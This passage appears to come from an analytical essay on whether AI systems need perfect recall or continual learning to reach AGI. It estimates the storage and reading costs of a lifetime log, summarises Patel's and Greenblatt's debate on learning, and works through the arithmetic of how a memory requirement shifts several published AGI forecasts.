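At ten times these prices, the disk space for the text would still cost less than $7. Storing the pictures costs more than most people could pay, though a company could afford it for a few machines. Deduplication would shrink the collection, because one second of a life usually looks much like the next. Neither record is complete storage, because the text leaves out faces and tones of voice, and one picture a second leaves out sound and most movement.

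Reading the log costs far more than storing it. At four tokens for every three words, the 80 years of text come to about 5.6 billion tokens. The longest inputs in Zhang and colleagues' puzzle experiments had about 790,000 tokens, enough for about four days of the log. A model would need about 7,100 inputs of that length to read all of it. If reading a million tokens cost $1, one pass would cost $5,600, and a system without a search program would need another pass for each new question.

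A search program avoids most of that reading, but it makes more mistakes as the log grows. If the office receives 200 e-mails of 100 words on each of 250 working days, a year's mail is 50,000 messages and about 30 megabytes, which would fit on almost any device. If the search wrongly picks out one irrelevant message in a thousand, the manager's request for the March e-mail brings up 50 wrong messages along with the right one, and 500 after ten years. Some of those will be from the same supplier about other delays. More disk space would not remove the wrong messages or help the model work out which delay the manager means and which messages a later one has replaced.

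### Whether missing memory delays AGI

The best-known argument that memory holds AI back comes from the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and co-write essays for his show. He rated their work five out of ten. The main problem was that, unlike his human editors, they didn't improve with practice. If all progress in AI stopped, he thought, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear.

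Patel compared using written notes to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try only once. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn to play from the instructions, however good they became. Patel also complained that Claude Code, a programming agent, would undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

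These examples describe two different failures. A full log would fix the second, since the agent could look up why it had made the change. It would not fix the saxophone failure, because reading even a perfect transcript of a thousand failed lessons doesn't teach someone to play. Perfect recall and continual learning are therefore separate requirements, and Patel's argument supports only continual learning.

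Khoja and Hiscott agreed that continual learning was the most uncertain gap between GPT-5 and AGI, and the only one that needed a breakthrough. They expected ordinary engineering to close the others. They thought continual learning would probably take a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024, rather than one as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They didn't accept a long context window as a substitute for continual learning.

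Others have more faith in the context window. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who pointed out in August 2025 that models already learn within their context and suggested training them to do it better, perhaps with weight updates along the way. In a reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt also thought that better continual learning could well come from in-context learning. He added that other problems, such as being easily confused, were holding AI back on most useful tasks.

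Greenblatt also disputed the saxophone comparison. He argued that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could do much the same. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and need many more examples to learn the same thing, but he regarded both as differences of degree.

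Greenblatt illustrated the second difference with a calculation. A human lifetime of thinking may take about 3 × 10²³ basic computing operations, and training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. A machine that learned as much as a person from each example, using a similar amount of computation, would become vastly superhuman almost immediately. He concluded that AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best human learners.

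Patel has since moved towards that order of events. He was still doubtful about the short term in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He found it odd to expect human-like learners soon while also backing the effort to train models on one checkable skill after another, since a system that could learn like a person wouldn't need that training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* and was less sceptical about the pace of progress.

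By November 2026, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He was impressed by how quickly AI had come to solve famous problems in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks much of AI research can be checked the same way.

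Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held the same view of memory and said that models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. He said that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the hardest in mathematics, but can't be his video editor. He now expects machines that are poor at learning on the job to do the research that produces better learners. If he is right, the gap in learning is real but may not delay AGI by much.

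### What the forecasts ask for

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because, as *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes, people who give dates are often talking about different things. Some of the milestones they predict explicitly require learning or memory, some require it implicitly, and some could be reached without it.

| Source and date | Milestone | Is learning or memory required? | Forecast |
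|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Does a small business's taxes from start to finish | Only for the length of the job | 50% by 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | Learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | Yes | 50% by 2032 |
| Khoja and Hiscott, October 2025 | Scores above 95% on the Hendrycks test | Yes | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Replaces the best human AI researchers | Not by name | Likely in 2027 |
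| AI Futures, November 2026 | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Not by name | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | Matches the best experts in every field | Not by name | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

The AI Futures figures come from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Their first milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update is based mainly on a report from METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, largely because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI's help alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They also extrapolate several trends in how good AI is at research and how much of it AI does, but their calculations don't include a memory test.

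Memory could still matter to what they predict. An AI system doing research has to know which experiments the team tried last month, though it could look that up in a log. The second milestone is more demanding, because Lifland and colleagues say such a system could automate all white-collar work, which would include the job of Patel's video editor. A system that replaced him would have to learn the show's preferences over time or edit well enough without learning them, so this forecast implicitly includes much of Patel's 2032 milestone.

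Others are more cautious about the same events. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In a debate that Patel hosted, Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures gave more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave it about 20%. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo and Erdil were discussing the same milestone, so the wide gap between them comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not from different definitions of memory.

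The effect of a learning requirement is easier to see within one person's forecasts. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI could do the tax job by 2028 and learn like a human by 2032, so the harder requirement added four years. An *AI 2027* writer replied that he expected a superhuman programmer in early 2028 and, because automated research would speed up later progress, flexible learning by the end of that year, so the requirement added less than a year to his forecast.

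Khoja's forecast is about a test score, so we can work out exactly how much it depends on memory. A system with full marks everywhere else and nothing for storage would score 90% and miss the 95% threshold. To pass, it would need more than five of the ten storage points. Full marks for associative and meaningful memory would bring it to 97%, so it could fail every verbatim item and still pass, provided it lost less than two points elsewhere. The definition of AGI itself requires 100%, so the forecast is for something slightly easier than AGI. A straight line through the 2023 and 2025 totals would reach 95% in about September 2028, close to Khoja's even-odds date. But a line through the two storage scores stays at zero, which is why he and Hiscott say this part needs a breakthrough.

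### Adding perfect recall

None of these milestones requires perfect recall, so dropping it would leave every date where it is. Adding it can only make a date later or leave it alone, because the system must then meet both requirements:

$$\text{date of AGI with perfect recall} = \max(\text{date of the other abilities},\ \text{date of perfect recall})$$

The size of the delay depends on what counts as recall. The next table multiplies two of the forecasts by the chance that a system that reached the milestone would also have perfect recall. These chances are invented to show the arithmetic, and each is the same for every year.

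| What the system must reproduce | Assumed chance that it can | Above 95% on the Hendrycks test by end of 2028 | The same by end of 2030 | Beats top experts before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Not needed | 50% | 80% | 35–65% |
| All the text it has received, using a log | 95% | 48% | 76% | 33–62% |
| The same text without a log | 50% | 25% | 40% | 18–33% |
| Everything it has seen and heard, without a log | 10% | 5% | 8% | 4–7% |

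The requirement hardly changes the forecast if the system can keep a log. If the chance rises steadily between the two dates, Khoja's even-odds date moves from the end of 2028 to about March 2029. Without a log, it moves past 2030. The weights would then have to hold every document word for word, and at Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, the 25 gigabytes of lifetime text would fill a model of about 56 billion parameters before it had learned anything else. Compression would reduce that number, but the text would still take up a large part of the system's weights, when it could be stored on about 63 cents' worth of disk.
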